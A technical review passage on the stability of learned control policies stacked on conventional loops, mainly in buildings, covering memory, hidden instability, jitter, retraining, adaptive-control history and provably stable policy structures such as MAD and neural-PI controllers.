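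A hand-written schedule that raises a setpoint by 5 °C at six in the morning makes the same kind of step. Ahmed and colleagues note that engineers normally use hand-tuned timers and gaps between switching thresholds to prevent heat pumps from starting too often.

### No hidden memory

The largest certified limit in the earlier example, a correction of up to about five times the deviation, applies only if the correction depends on the present deviation alone. Many policies also depend on the past. A recurrent policy carries an internal state from one step to the next, and other policies take a stack of recent measurements as input.

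Memory makes the gain depend on how long a deviation lasts. Suppose a policy updates its internal state h as h⁺ = 0.9h + y, where y is the deviation, and outputs h. A sudden deviation of 1 °C changes the output by 1 at first, but if the deviation lasts, the output climbs to 10. With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, it climbs to 100. With a factor of 1, it grows without limit, like the integral in a PI controller, and can wind up in the same way. The standard remedy for windup stops one known sum from growing, but a recurrent network may spread that sum over hundreds of internal values.

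Stacked measurements can instead amplify fast changes. If the output is 11 times the present deviation minus 10 times the previous one, a constant deviation of 1 °C gives an output of 1, but a deviation that alternates between 1 °C and −1 °C at every step gives outputs that alternate between 21 and −21. An engineer who tests the policy only with slowly changing inputs would measure a gain of about 1.

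The loop with Kτ = 1.14 also tends to swing with a period of about eight minutes. A policy that responds mainly to the reading from four minutes ago is half a cycle late, so a correction that opposes the old deviation pushes in the same direction as the present one.

*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a recurrent policy above a conventional control loop. The policy cannot measure the building's whole thermal state, so it infers the rest from past observations. It adjusts the thermostat setpoint in small steps within a comfort range, and the existing PID controller, a PI controller with an extra term for the error's rate of change, operates the heating. This stack can store past errors in the policy's internal state, the setpoint (which sums all earlier adjustments), and the controller's integral. Modeling the policy as a fixed function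 of the present temperature leaves out the first two.

PI controllers, timers and threshold rules have memory too, but an engineer can see what they store and reset it.

### Good performance and internal stability

The bounds in the previous section assume that the conventional loop is internally stable, meaning that a small disturbance at any point leaves every signal bounded. A policy that replaces a conventional controller can score perfectly on its task without having this property.

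Sznaier and Bozdag (2025), in *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems*, show this with a plant that has a single state. Without control, any deviation grows by 10% at each step:

yₖ₊₁ = 1.1 yₖ + uₖ

The output y has to follow a target that jumps to some value, stays there for a while and returns to zero. With e for the target minus the output, the score is the 2-norm of e, and lower is better. A direct numerical search over simple controllers, without any model of the plant, found

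uₖ = uₖ₋₁ + eₖ − 1.1 eₖ₋₁

This controller reaches the new target in one step and stays there exactly. Its score is about 9% lower (lower is better) than the best any internally stable linear controller can achieve.

If a disturbance adds 0.001 to the control signal once while the target is zero, the controller removes most of the resulting deviation, but 0.0001 remains. This deviation then grows by 10% at each step and reaches 1 after about 97 further steps. The control signal stays at zero throughout, because eₖ − 1.1 eₖ₋₁ is zero for an error that grows at exactly this rate. Control theorists call this an unstable pole-zero cancellation. The factor 1.1 in the controller cancels the plant's own growth factor of 1.1 in the path from target to error, so the score does not reflect the growth, even though it is still present in the plant.

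Two obvious precautions do not help. Sznaier and Bozdag added noise to the target during training and obtained the same controller. They also penalised the size of the control signal, which changed the controller's parameters but kept the cancellation. They prove that no continuous controller with finite memory, linear or nonlinear, can both match the better score and be internally stable. A small neural network, which they trained in 36 seconds, matched the score, but its output grew without bound once they added noise to the control signal.

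Adding the noise to the control signal during training produced an internally stable controller but reduced performance by 25%. Many reinforcement-learning programs already add noise there by randomising the policy's actions during exploration, so the counterexample applies most directly to optimisation in a noise-free simulator. But the right place to add noise depends on the plant. In a second example, the output is the sum of the last two control values, so a control signal that alternates between equal positive and negative values cancels out. Training with noise on the control signal did not help in that case, and small changes in the target drove the control signal to ever larger values.

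Another remedy is to stabilise the plant first and then train a second controller on top. This works for minimum-phase plants, but not for plants like the one in the second example, where a lasting control signal can have no effect on the output. In a control stack, the existing inner loops often already stabilise the plant. A policy that only chooses setpoints for those loops is therefore less exposed to this fault than one that replaces the controller of an unstable plant.

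Engineers can make the same mistake by hand, but with a written formula they can find the cancellation by algebra.

### Jittery actions in trained policies

The output of many trained policies jitters rapidly around a steady average. *ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) explains that training often fails to correct this because the plant's inertia smooths the commands. A jittery command and a steady one with the same average lead to almost the same result, so training does not favor the steady one. In the loop with two lags, for example, a setpoint that alternates by 0.5 °C around its average every second moves the temperature by only about 0.00002 °C. But the same alternation would make a PI controller with a proportional gain of 10 percentage points per degree move its actuator by 10 points every second. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) warns that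 such adjustments wear out valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment.

*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) attributes jitter to policies that respond too strongly to small changes in the measured state, which is again the problem of high local gain. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning tends to exploit fast signals to gain reward. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), the high-frequency share of a humanoid robot policy's action changes was 0.063 when it was trained without smoothing, compared with 0.009 for a baseline trained with smoothness penalties. The policy trained without smoothing also tracked its target movements better, so jitter can sometimes be useful to the task.

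### Training the defects away

Defenders of learned controllers can argue that these faults come from particular training runs and that better training removes them. Simulations provide good evidence of this for jitter. Shamass trained a second network to imitate a smoothed version of the first network's actions. On a driving simulator, this reduced steering jitter by a factor of 14 to 21 and the reward by 6.3%, with no significant change in completed trips or crashes. A conventional filter with the same effect would have delayed the steering by about 0.84 seconds. Kwak and Hwang added a penalty for actions that differed from the one expected a step earlier. On a simulated hopping robot, this reduced their measure of jitter by 17% with no loss of reward. Young and Pugeault report that a penalty on diverging trajectories made Dreamer V3 policies much less chaotic.

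However, smoother control can reduce reward. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) penalised abrupt changes over the last four actions. The actions became smoother on all four benchmark tasks, and equipment in a simulated two-zone building switched 60% less often. They describe the performance as competitive in the abstract, but average reward fell by about 30% on two of the benchmarks. The method also gives the policy its last three actions as input, so the smoother policy has more memory.

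The form of the penalty also affects which changes the policy favours. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* gives one option that penalises a change of size c by log(1 + c), so that occasional large adjustments do not dominate the reward. The penalty for a change of 4 units is then 1.6 in a single step but 2.8 in four steps of one unit. This discourages constant small movements but favours the large single steps that excite fast dynamics. A squared penalty favours small steps instead, since the single step is penalised by 16 and the four small ones by a total of 4.

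A penalty also lowers the average of what it measures during training, but it doesn't limit the worst case. Only a network whose structure caps its gain keeps that cap for every input, including inputs absent from training. A cap that is too tight can harm performance, as Barbara and colleagues found on the pendulum when they lowered it from 4 to 3.

Finally, a policy can avoid the penalty by operating in a way that real equipment cannot. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* counted the compressor as running whenever its output exceeded 0.1% of capacity. In the milder of the two test periods, the SAC policy kept it running at an average of 9.8%. The paper gives 10 to 20% as the lowest output at which a real variable-speed compressor runs stably, so a real unit would have had to switch off part of the time, and the policy might not achieve zero starts on hardware.

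## Assumptions broken by retraining, new conditions and other controllers

A bound calculated for one fixed policy can also fail later if engineers retrain the policy, technicians retune neighbouring loops, the plant enters conditions that were rare in the training data, or a second learned policy starts to adapt.

### Retraining as a third timescale

Switching between two stable policies can destabilise a plant if it happens often enough. Suppose a policy controls the cooling of two rooms, whose errors are a and b. Two versions of the policy act as follows at each step:

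Version A: a⁺ = 0.5a + 2b, b⁺ = 0.5b

Version B: a⁺ = 0.5a, b⁺ = 2a + 0.5b

Each version halves both errors but overreacts in one room to the error in the other. If the second room starts 1 °C too warm and only version A runs, the first room's error rises to 2 °C and then shrinks towards zero. If the versions instead alternate at every step, the largest error is 4.25 °C after two steps and 19 °C after four. Any sequence of the two versions is safe if changes are at least five steps apart, because the overall error at each change is then at most two thirds of what it was at the previous change.

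A more general rule covers gradual drift. A stable policy shrinks some measure of the plant's distance from rest by a factor q at each step. A retrained policy has its own measure, on which the same state may be up to μ times as large. With N steps between updates, the distance dies away if

μqᴺ < 1

A small update keeps μ close to 1. If q is 0.95 and μ is 1.04, the policy can change at every step. If μ is 1.4, each version must run for at least seven steps. Learning therefore adds a third timescale, above those of the inner loop and the policy, and it has to be slow compared with the time the whole stack takes to settle.

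The rule assumes that every intermediate version is stable, but a blend of two stable policies can be unstable. Halfway between versions A and B, each room's new error is half its own previous error plus all of the other room's. If both rooms are 1 °C too warm, both are 1.5 °C too warm a step later. A slow blend from A to B is unstable for most of the way, while switching in a single step is harmless.

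A policy that acts every five minutes and changes once a day runs for 288 steps between updates, so the main risk is that a new version is itself unstable. The pace of updates matters more for programs that learn continuously. *Control-Theoretic Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, 2026) analyses the simultaneous processes of handling measurements, evaluating the policy and improving it, and uses singular perturbation theory to derive conditions under which the policy converges. The analysis covers problems with finitely many states and actions and, like the earlier results on learning rates, applies only to training.

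### The warning from adaptive control

Control engineers encountered the dangers of continuous learning long before they used neural networks. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains during operation so that the plant's output follows a chosen model. By 1980, several researchers had proved that such controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the engineer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between its input and output. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated what happens when the design leaves out some of the plant's fast dynamics.

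The controller was designed for a plant with a single lag of one second, but the simulated plant also had a fast, well-damped response at about 15 radians per second. The controller adapted two gains, one on the target and one on the measured output. The strength of the output feedback, k, started at 0.65. With the gains frozen, the loop is stable for any k below about 17, so the initial gain margin was a factor of 26.

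In one run, the target was zero and a constant disturbance of 3 acted on the output. The adaptation rule then reduces to

dk/dt = y²

The right-hand side is never negative, so k can only rise. While it rises slowly, the output stays close to 3/(1 + 2k). Inserting this and solving gives

(1 + 2k)³ = 54t + 12.2

so k reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. In that time the error falls from 1.3 to less than 0.1. An operator who watched only the error would see it improve until the loop became unstable. In the simulation too, the output seemed to settle for a long time while the gain kept growing, and instability followed.

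A sinusoidal disturbance of any frequency can cause the same drift. The disturbance appears in both the output and the error, and the product of two sine waves of the same frequency generally has a nonzero average. A smaller disturbance only delays instability. According to Rohrs and colleagues, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time.

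In another run, the target contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant delays a signal by half a cycle. The adaptation amplified this wave more and more until the wave reinforced itself. This time the system became unstable while both gains were still well inside the range where it is stable if they are frozen. A slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second caused no instability. As with the two alternating policies, the stability of every frozen version did not guarantee that the changing system was stable.

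### Replies to Rohrs

Karl Johan Åström replied, in a commentary printed with the paper, that the trouble came from the data. A constant target provides enough information to determine only one gain, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of gains along a line therefore fitted equally well, and a disturbance could push the controller along that line. A sufficiently strong, slow variation in the target would determine both gains. If the target cannot be varied this way, he recommended monitoring how informative the signals are and, when they are poor, adding small test movements or switching the adaptation off. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that such variation helps but warned that the system may then tolerate only extremely small disturbances.

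A later paper, *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013), caps the adapted gain. For a plant with one modelled lag, it proves that all signals stay bounded for any bounded target and for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. The plant must be stable with the gain held at the cap, so the engineer still has to know something about the neglected dynamics. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) also modifies the adaptation rule to handle such examples.

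For neural networks, *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability as long as the neglected dynamics stay below a small threshold. A larger network may describe the plant better and so reduce the neglected dynamics, but it can also have larger Lipschitz constants, which lower the threshold.

A policy that engineers retrain overnight does not adapt during the day, so it avoids the self-reinforcing wave, but it can still drift. If a building holds nearly the same setpoints all summer, the data contain little information about how the plant responds to changes, and many different policies fit them equally well. Altın and Barton constructed a counterexample, inspired by Rohrs's, for iterative learning control, which updates a controller between repetitions of a task. They found the same lack of robustness to neglected dynamics, so pausing between updates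 does not remove the problem.

An engineer can detect drift by measuring each new version's local gain at a fixed set of operating points and plotting it by version. A steady rise is a warning even if the reward is improving. The engineer can also record how much the setpoints and loads have varied since the last update to decide when to skip retraining.

### When a technician retunes another loop

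The environment a policy learns in includes the other controllers, at the settings they had during training. For example, if a policy changes a setpoint every five minutes, its environment includes the PI loop beneath it, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the setpoint in that time.

1. During training, the loop is slow and closes 40% of the gap. To remove an error of 1 °C by the next update, the setpoint must be 2.5 °C away from the present temperature, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. The policy learns to ask for that.
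2. A technician finds the loop sluggish and raises its gains. It now closes 90% of the gap in five minutes, without overshoot.
3. The policy meets a 1 °C error and asks for the same 2.5 °C. The temperature moves by 2.25 °C, so a room that was 1 °C too warm becomes 1.25 °C too cold.
4. The next correction leaves it almost 1.6 °C too warm, and the swings continue to grow.

The technician's improvement to the inner loop made the stack unstable. A faster inner loop increases timescale separation, but the reduced system, which assumes the inner loop settles completely between updates, is unstable here. It would turn a 1 °C error into −1.5 °C. This fault did not show during training because the inner loop was slow.

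The same change also invalidates predictions based on the old data. If the plant has a minimum allowed temperature, a check like the one Luo and colleagues used would predict a drop of 1 °C and could allow an action that lowers the temperature by 2.25 °C.

After the PI controllers are retuned, retraining on all past data corrects the policy only slowly. At the rate that Luo and colleagues recorded, a plant has about 120,000 examples after a year. One week under the new tuning adds about 2,300, or 2% of the total. Engineers can give recent data more weight or add the PI gains as inputs, but the policy can learn the effect of those gains only if they varied in the data.

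Anderson (2005) explains in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* that, in adaptive control, a plant model identified under one controller is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so changing to a controller that looks good on the model may introduce instability. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon warn in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control* that one method of choosing controllers directly from measured performance can also sometimes connect a destabilising controller.

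Comparing each predicted temperature with the measured one would show the effect of the retuning at the first update, when the policy's model predicts a change of 1 °C and the sensor shows 2.25 °C. A log of every controller's settings would then show the cause.

### Conditions that ordinary tests miss

Average performance on recorded data can hide rare conditions in which a policy does badly. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, present ReGuard, a program developed at Princeton that searches for such conditions. Its measure is regret, the reward that a policy loses compared with a better controller under the same conditions:

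R(e) = J(πₑ*, e) − J(π, e)

Here e is a sequence of network conditions such as bandwidth and delay, J is the total reward, π is the learned controller, and πₑ* is the best of a set of reference controllers for that sequence. Conditions that are bad for every controller produce little regret, so the search concentrates on conditions where a reference controller would have done better. A second reinforcement-learning program generates the conditions step by step, with the regret as its reward.

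Hè and colleagues prove that the sequence found has a regret at most ε + δ below the worst possible value. Here ε is how far the search stops from its best result, and δ is how far the reference falls short of the best controller in the reference set. The theorem assumes both values, so a small regret does not rule out a serious weakness in the policy, although a large regret proves that one exists.

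They tested three published controllers in the environments where these had trained:

- **Sage** decides how fast a computer sends data. Its average shortfall was 1.7% on ordinary network recordings, 41% under random conditions and 64% under the conditions that ReGuard found.
- **Park** distributes jobs among ten servers. Its shortfall rose from 0.3% to 43% according to one part of the paper, or 33% according to another. The best earlier search method found only 7%.
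- **Pensieve** chooses the quality of streamed video. Its average loss was almost seven times as large as under random conditions.

The failures followed recognisable patterns. When bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second in one test, Sage cut the data in transit from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to return to half the earlier level. BBR, a hand-written method, took 50 milliseconds. Park sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, compared with 5.6% under ordinary workloads, although at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. Pensieve kept requesting video that the connection could not carry.

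The results for Sage and Park are more convincing because the references were existing hand-written methods, although ReGuard chose the best one for each sequence afterwards. Pensieve's reference picked the best video quality using future bandwidth, so no real controller could recover all of the loss measured against it. The search does not estimate how often the bad conditions occur, and it measures lost performance, not instability.

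Retraining on the difficult cases was a poor remedy. For Sage, it at best roughly halved the shortfall under ReGuard's conditions, and it made the shortfall on ordinary recordings up to about fifteen times as large. The ordinary shortfall also grew by up to 81% for Park and 24% for Pensieve. Hè and colleagues instead left each policy unchanged and added simple rules that correct its action in states they had identified as risky. These rules removed 79 to 85% of the shortfall in the hardest cases and slightly improved ordinary performance. When they repeated the search against the protected version of Sage and updated the rules three times, the largest average shortfall they could find fell from 64% to 3.8%.

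A building engineer could run the same kind of search in a simulator, with the existing sequence of operations as the reference and with weather and occupancy as the conditions. During operation, a monitor can compare each measurement with its range in the training data, but it will miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. One of ReGuard's rules for Sage detects such a combination, in which packet loss has just surged and the delivery rate is very low, yet the delay is short. In that situation, Sage limits its sending rate more than network conditions require.

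### Actions that never happened

Lower layers can clip, delay or reject a policy's action. If the training data contain only the requested action, the learning program attributes the result to an action the plant never received. This problem occurred in the field trial in an Indiana house, described in a later section.

Suppose a policy requests changes to a room's temperature setpoint, and each executed change of 1 °C moves the room temperature by 1 °C before the next update. In humid weather, a rule in the building management system rejects the request and keeps the old setpoint. The policy has no humidity sensor. If the rule rejects 60% of the requests in the training data, a request for 1 °C appears to move the room temperature by only 0.4 °C on average, so the policy learns to request 2.5 °C to correct an error of 1 °C. When dry weather arrives, every request goes through and the temperature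 starts to oscillate, because each correction turns the error into −1.5 times its previous value.

A fixed limit can hide a similar fault. If the management system raises every chilled-water request below 6.5 °C to 6.5 °C, requests for 4 °C and 6.5 °C have identical results in the data, so nothing in training discourages the policy from requesting 4 °C. The fault has no effect until someone removes the limit or moves the policy to a plant without it.

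A rule that alters the policy's actions does not necessarily cause an error. If the rule stays the same and the policy can observe the conditions that trigger it, the rule is part of the environment, and the policy can learn how the plant responds to its requests. A model of the plant itself, however, needs the actions actually executed.

The data log should therefore store both the requested and the executed action at every step. The share of steps on which they differ shows how serious the problem is, and sorting those steps by weather, load and time of day can reveal the rule responsible. A sudden rise or fall in that share means the environment has changed.

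### Costs moved to other loops

A policy can improve its reward by making another controller use more energy. Suppose a chiller uses 100 kW, and the policy's reward counts only this power. Raising the chilled-water temperature saves 3 kW per degree. The building's fans use 20 kW to blow air at 13 °C into rooms at 24 °C. The coil valves are already fully open, so the supply air also warms by one degree for each degree the water warms.

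The room controllers respond by increasing the airflow. To remove the same heat, the airflow has to rise in inverse proportion to the temperature difference between the room and the supply air, which starts at 11 °C. Fan power, like pump power, grows with roughly the cube of the flow:

| Increase in water temperature | Relative airflow | Chiller power | Fan power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1.00 | 100 kW | 20.0 kW | 120.0 kW |
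| 1 °C | 1.10 | 97 kW | 26.6 kW | 123.6 kW |
| 2 °C | 1.22 | 94 kW | 36.5 kW | 130.5 kW |

At 2 °C, the policy's reward shows a 6% saving, but total power has risen by 9%. Adding room comfort to the reward would not help, because the fans keep the rooms at 24 °C.

The best choice also depends on fan power, which the reward omits. If the fans use only 5 kW, as they might at night, making the water one degree warmer adds 1.7 kW of fan power but saves 3 kW at the chiller. A fixed ban on warmer water would therefore forgo a net saving of 1.3 kW. If the reward includes fan power and the policy can observe it, training can find the right balance between fan and chiller power.

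Shifting work to the other loop is also a stability problem, because it uses up that loop's spare capacity. If the fans can increase the airflow by only 20%, they reach their limit before the water is 2 °C warmer. The rooms then start to warm, and the integral terms in the room controllers may wind up. The fans can no longer keep the rooms cool on a sunny afternoon that they could previously handle.

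Engineers can detect this by comparing the policy's reported saving with the building's total electricity use, adjusted for weather and occupancy. They should also track how far the neighbouring actuators are from their limits, how long they stay at those limits and how often they start, since an energy meter does not measure lost reserve or wear.

### Two layers that learn at once

When two policies retrain together, each learns from data that the other's next update makes obsolete. Suppose two policies cool one open-plan floor that needs 10 kW of cooling. Every night, each retrains on the day's data as if the other would keep supplying the same amount. On the first day each supplies 4 kW, and the floor is too warm. That night, each retrains to supply 6 kW, the amount needed on top of the other's 4 kW. On the second day they supply 12 kW together, and the floor is too cold. Both then retrain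 to supply 4 kW again, and the cycle repeats every two days.

Each update is correct for the data it used. If only one policy retrains on the first night, it moves to 6 kW while the other stays at 4 kW, and the total is the correct 10 kW. The other policy's next update then changes nothing. If both retrain but move only halfway to their new values, both reach 5 kW.

Taking turns does not always work. If each policy's sensor is closer to the other's air outlet, each kilowatt from the other may affect its reading as much as 1.2 kW of its own. Any departure from the balanced split then grows by a factor of 1.2 at each update, or by 44% each time both have had a turn. The engineer has to change what the policies measure or give the task to one of them.

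A PI controller with automatic tuning can be a second learner. If it adjusts its gains while a policy above it retrains, each changes the conditions under which the other learned.

Ordinary control alarms may miss such a cycle because temperatures can be steady within each day. Engineers can log the date of every update alongside the measurements and look for swings whose period is a multiple of the retraining interval. To test the cause, they can freeze one learner for several update cycles. If the swings stop while the other learner continues to learn, the interaction between the two probably caused them.

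## Policies designed to keep a stability guarantee

Engineers can build a policy whose structure rules out some of these failures regardless of how it is trained. They can also train an ordinary network and look for a stability proof before using it. In both cases, the proof depends on assumptions about the other loops in the control stack.

### Networks with a capped gain

The simplest structure caps the policy network's Lipschitz constant. The network alternates weight matrices with activations, which are nonlinear functions whose slope usually lies between 0 and 1. A matrix can enlarge a signal by at most a factor of its spectral norm, so the product of all the matrices' norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalisation enforces the cap by rescaling each matrix according to its norm.

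The product can be much too high. For example, the network

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its steepest slope is 1. Its two layers have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with a norm of √2, which gives a bound of 2. The product ignores the minus sign, which makes the two paths cancel. LipSDP, a 2019 algorithm that Ma and colleagues describe, analyses the weights of all layers together with the slope limits of the activations. For this network it gives exactly 1.

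A loose bound lowers performance because it forces the true slope far below the cap. Barbara and colleagues found that spectral normalisation severely reduced performance in undisturbed conditions. Sandwich layers, a newer and more flexible construction, made policies more robust without this loss.

The cap covers only the policy, so a stability guarantee also requires a limit for the rest of the stack, for example from the small-gain theorem.

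### Checking a finished network

A stability proof for a trained network can replace each activation with an inequality. For the S-shaped function tanh, the ratio tanh(v)/v lies between 0 and 1 for every v, and between 0.48 and 1 when v is within ±2.

Suppose a deviation x grows by 10% at each step without control, and a one-neuron network subtracts 0.5 tanh(x):

x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.5 tanh(x)

Within ±2, the next deviation is between 0.6 and 0.86 times the present one, so the deviation shrinks toward zero. Without the restriction to ±2, the ratio could be close to 0 and the proof would fail, as it should, because a deviation above 5 grows. Such a check therefore certifies a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the plant returns to rest.

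For larger networks, a program writes the inequalities as quadratic constraints and searches for a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from rest that falls at every step. Ma and colleagues apply this to a plant with a known linear part and an uncertain part, and use an integral quadratic constraint to limit how the uncertain part can behave. The controller has to measure every state of the plant. The program finds the largest ellipsoid of safe starting states it can.

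Their rule for irregular sampling compares the change since the last reading with the plant's distance from rest and carries over unused tolerance from earlier steps.

In the one-neuron example, a simpler rule shows the trade-off between sending fewer readings and certifying a larger region. Suppose the rule sends a new reading whenever the old one is wrong by more than 20% of the present deviation. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so using the old reading changes the control by at most 0.1x, and the next deviation is at most 0.96x. With a tolerance of 30%, the bound rises to 1.01x and the proof fails. If the engineer certifies only deviations within ±1, the tolerance can be as high as 56%, so readings can be less frequent.

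Ma and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum. It leaves the trained network unchanged, so the main cost is the modelling.

### Searching only among stabilising controllers

Another approach searches only among stable policies. According to the survey *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024), the approach goes back to a 1976 result by Youla and colleagues for linear plants. They represented each stabilising linear controller by a stable system, so a designer can search over stable systems instead. Early nonlinear versions required inverting an operator, which made optimisation difficult. Since 2022, researchers have used neural networks that are stable for any choice of weights.

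One way to keep a stability guarantee is to give the controller a model of the plant and have it respond only to the difference between the model's prediction and the measurement. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses this structure to separate disturbances from the plant's own dynamics. If the model is exact, the difference contains only outside disturbances, so the controller's actions do not affect its own input. If the plant is also stable on its own, the loop is stable if and only if the learned response to the disturbances is stable, a condition that *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) quotes.

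Furieri and colleagues point out that no known type of network can represent all stable responses and only those. They also note that a policy that receives only disturbances has difficulty learning even a simple rule such as "act in proportion to the error", because it has to infer the error from the whole history of disturbances. Their MAD (magnitude and direction) policies give the network direct access to the state.

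### MAD worked through

Take a room where x is the deviation from the target temperature and u is the policy's change to the setpoint. The loops beneath the policy close a fifth of the gap at each step. The policy is built in four steps:

1. **Plant model.** The general form is xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁) + wₜ, where w is the disturbance. Here it is xₜ = 0.8xₜ₋₁ + 0.2uₜ₋₁ + wₜ. The theorem requires this system to be stable already, so that inputs and disturbances with a finite p-norm produce deviations with a finite p-norm.
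2. **Disturbance.** The policy calculates wₜ = xₜ − f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁). The starting deviation counts as the first disturbance.
3. **Magnitude.** A stable filter M turns the disturbances into an allowance. In this example, mₜ = 0.5mₜ₋₁ + wₜ. The designer may add a term aₜ(x₀) that depends only on the starting state and has a finite p-norm.
4. **Direction.** An ordinary network D reads the state and outputs a value between −1 and 1.

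The command is the product of the allowance and the direction:

uₜ = |Mₜ(w₀, …, wₜ) + aₜ(x₀)| · Dₜ(x₀, …, xₜ)

If w has a finite p-norm, the filtered signal M(w) has one too, because the filter is stable. Adding the term a keeps the norm finite, and multiplying by D cannot increase it. So u has a finite p-norm and, by the assumption in step 1, so does x. For any finite p, the deviation therefore goes to zero.

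This argument does not use the slope of D. The bound is unaffected if the network is steep, jumps between extreme values or has a memory, although each of these breaks the earlier bounds.

After a single disturbance of 1 °C, the allowance is 1 °C, then 0.5 °C, then 0.25 °C, whatever the network does:

| Behaviour of the direction network | Deviation after 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (policy has no effect) | 0.33 °C | 0.01 °C |
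| Always opposes the deviation fully | 0.13 °C | below 0.01 °C |
| Always pushes the wrong way | 0.53 °C | 0.02 °C |

A badly trained network delays the recovery but can't prevent it. Furieri and colleagues also prove that, with an exact model, every stabilising policy can take this form. In practice, the available filters limit the choice of policies.

MAD was tested on two simulated vehicles that had to swap sides through a narrow corridor. A proportional controller already brought each vehicle to its target but did not avoid collisions. MAD policies closely matched the performance of an ordinary network, even after the vehicles' starting areas were swapped. Policies that received only disturbances as input did worse in that test. MAD used about 1,900 parameters and the ordinary network about 450. The stability guarantee did not cover collisions, which were discouraged only by the training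 cost.

### When the MAD model is wrong

If the model is wrong, the calculated disturbance partly depends on the policy's own actions, and the feedback returns. Furieri and colleagues prove that the loop stays stable if

γ(M) < 1 / (γ(Δ)(γ(𝓕) + 1))

Here γ(M) is the filter's gain, γ(Δ) is the gain of the model error, and γ(𝓕) is how strongly the real plant amplifies inputs and disturbances.

Suppose a technician speeds up the room's inner loop so that it closes two fifths of the gap at each step, while the policy keeps the old model. The model error is now 0.2(u − x), which has a gain of 0.2, and the real plant amplifies a lasting disturbance 2.5 times. The filter's gain must therefore stay below 1/(0.2 × 3.5), or about 1.43. The example filter has a gain of 2, so the theorem no longer covers it. Scaling the allowance by 0.7 would restore the guarantee. The condition is stricter than this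 loop needs, though. A direct calculation shows that the loop stays stable with the full allowance, whatever the direction network does.

MAD also works without any model, using uₜ = |aₜ(x₀)| · Dₜ. Its stability guarantee then holds after any retuning that leaves the other loops stable. However, the allowance has to fade, because otherwise it is only an authority limit. If it starts at 2 °C and shrinks by 10% a step, only 0.01 °C is left after 50 steps, and the policy can hardly respond to a disturbance that arrives later. This suits a vehicle driving to a target better than a building that runs all year.

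### Contraction

A system is contracting in a region if the distance between any two trajectories there shrinks exponentially. Contraction is useful when a planner keeps moving the target, because the trajectories don't have to approach a fixed resting point.

Song, Slotine and Pham (2024), in *Stable Modular Control via Contraction Theory for Reinforcement Learning*, use this property for a learned low-level controller. They transform the plant's variables so that these form a chain in which each variable affects only those further along. If each link contracts alone and the connections are bounded, the whole chain contracts. Each link has its own network, which reads the transformed variable s and its integral S over time. For a single link with ds/dt = Λs + Ra, where a is the network's output, the conditions are

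R ∂a/∂s + Λ < −α

R ∂a/∂S < −α

for some positive α. With Λ = 0.5 and R = 2, the network's slope with respect to s must stay below −0.25, and its slope with respect to S must be negative. The network therefore has to oppose both the present and the accumulated error everywhere, much like a PI controller whose gains vary with the state.

The theorem requires a local linear model of the plant at every moment, and the plant must have as many inputs as outputs. The transformation must eventually stop changing, and the controller must recompute it at every step, which takes a lot of computation for large systems. The proof also assumes continuous time, so it suits a fast low-level controller rather than a policy that acts every few minutes.

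Song and colleagues simulated a task in which a peg had to touch an elastic surface with a chosen force. An unconstrained policy trained with PPO oscillated in 8 of 8,000 runs (0.1%, though the paper gives 0.01%). When they changed the time constants, stiffness and surface shape, the unconstrained policy had large errors in 163 of 8,000 runs, while the constrained policy kept its accuracy.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to open a box and push an obstacle aside, and only the constrained version learned to do it. Without the constraint, the arm made unstable movements past the goal. Conventional low-level controllers were stable but did not find the whole path within 12 million steps. Song and colleagues caution that the simulator's soft contacts may have made the task easier.

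### Policies that contain or tune a PI controller

Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees*, replace the two constant gains of a PI controller with learned functions. With ȳ for the setpoint and s for the accumulated error, the controller is

u = p(ȳ − y) + r(s), where ds/dt = ȳ − y

Training may give p and r any shape as long as both are strictly increasing. Using gradients of convex functions as the networks extends this property to several variables. An earlier version for networked systems (2022) used separate single-variable functions for each node.

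The theorem requires the plant to be passive around every resting point, not just one. There must be a stored energy E with

dE/dt ≤ −ρ(y − y*)² + (y − y*)(u − u*)

where the asterisk marks values at rest and ρ is positive. The proof adds a second energy for the integral term, which changes at the rate −(y − ȳ)(r(s) − r(s*)). At rest y* = ȳ, so the terms with r cancel and leave

dV/dt ≤ −ρ(y − ȳ)² + (y − ȳ)(p(ȳ − y) − p(0))

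Because p is increasing, the last product is never positive. The total energy V therefore falls until the error is zero, whatever the network's weights are.

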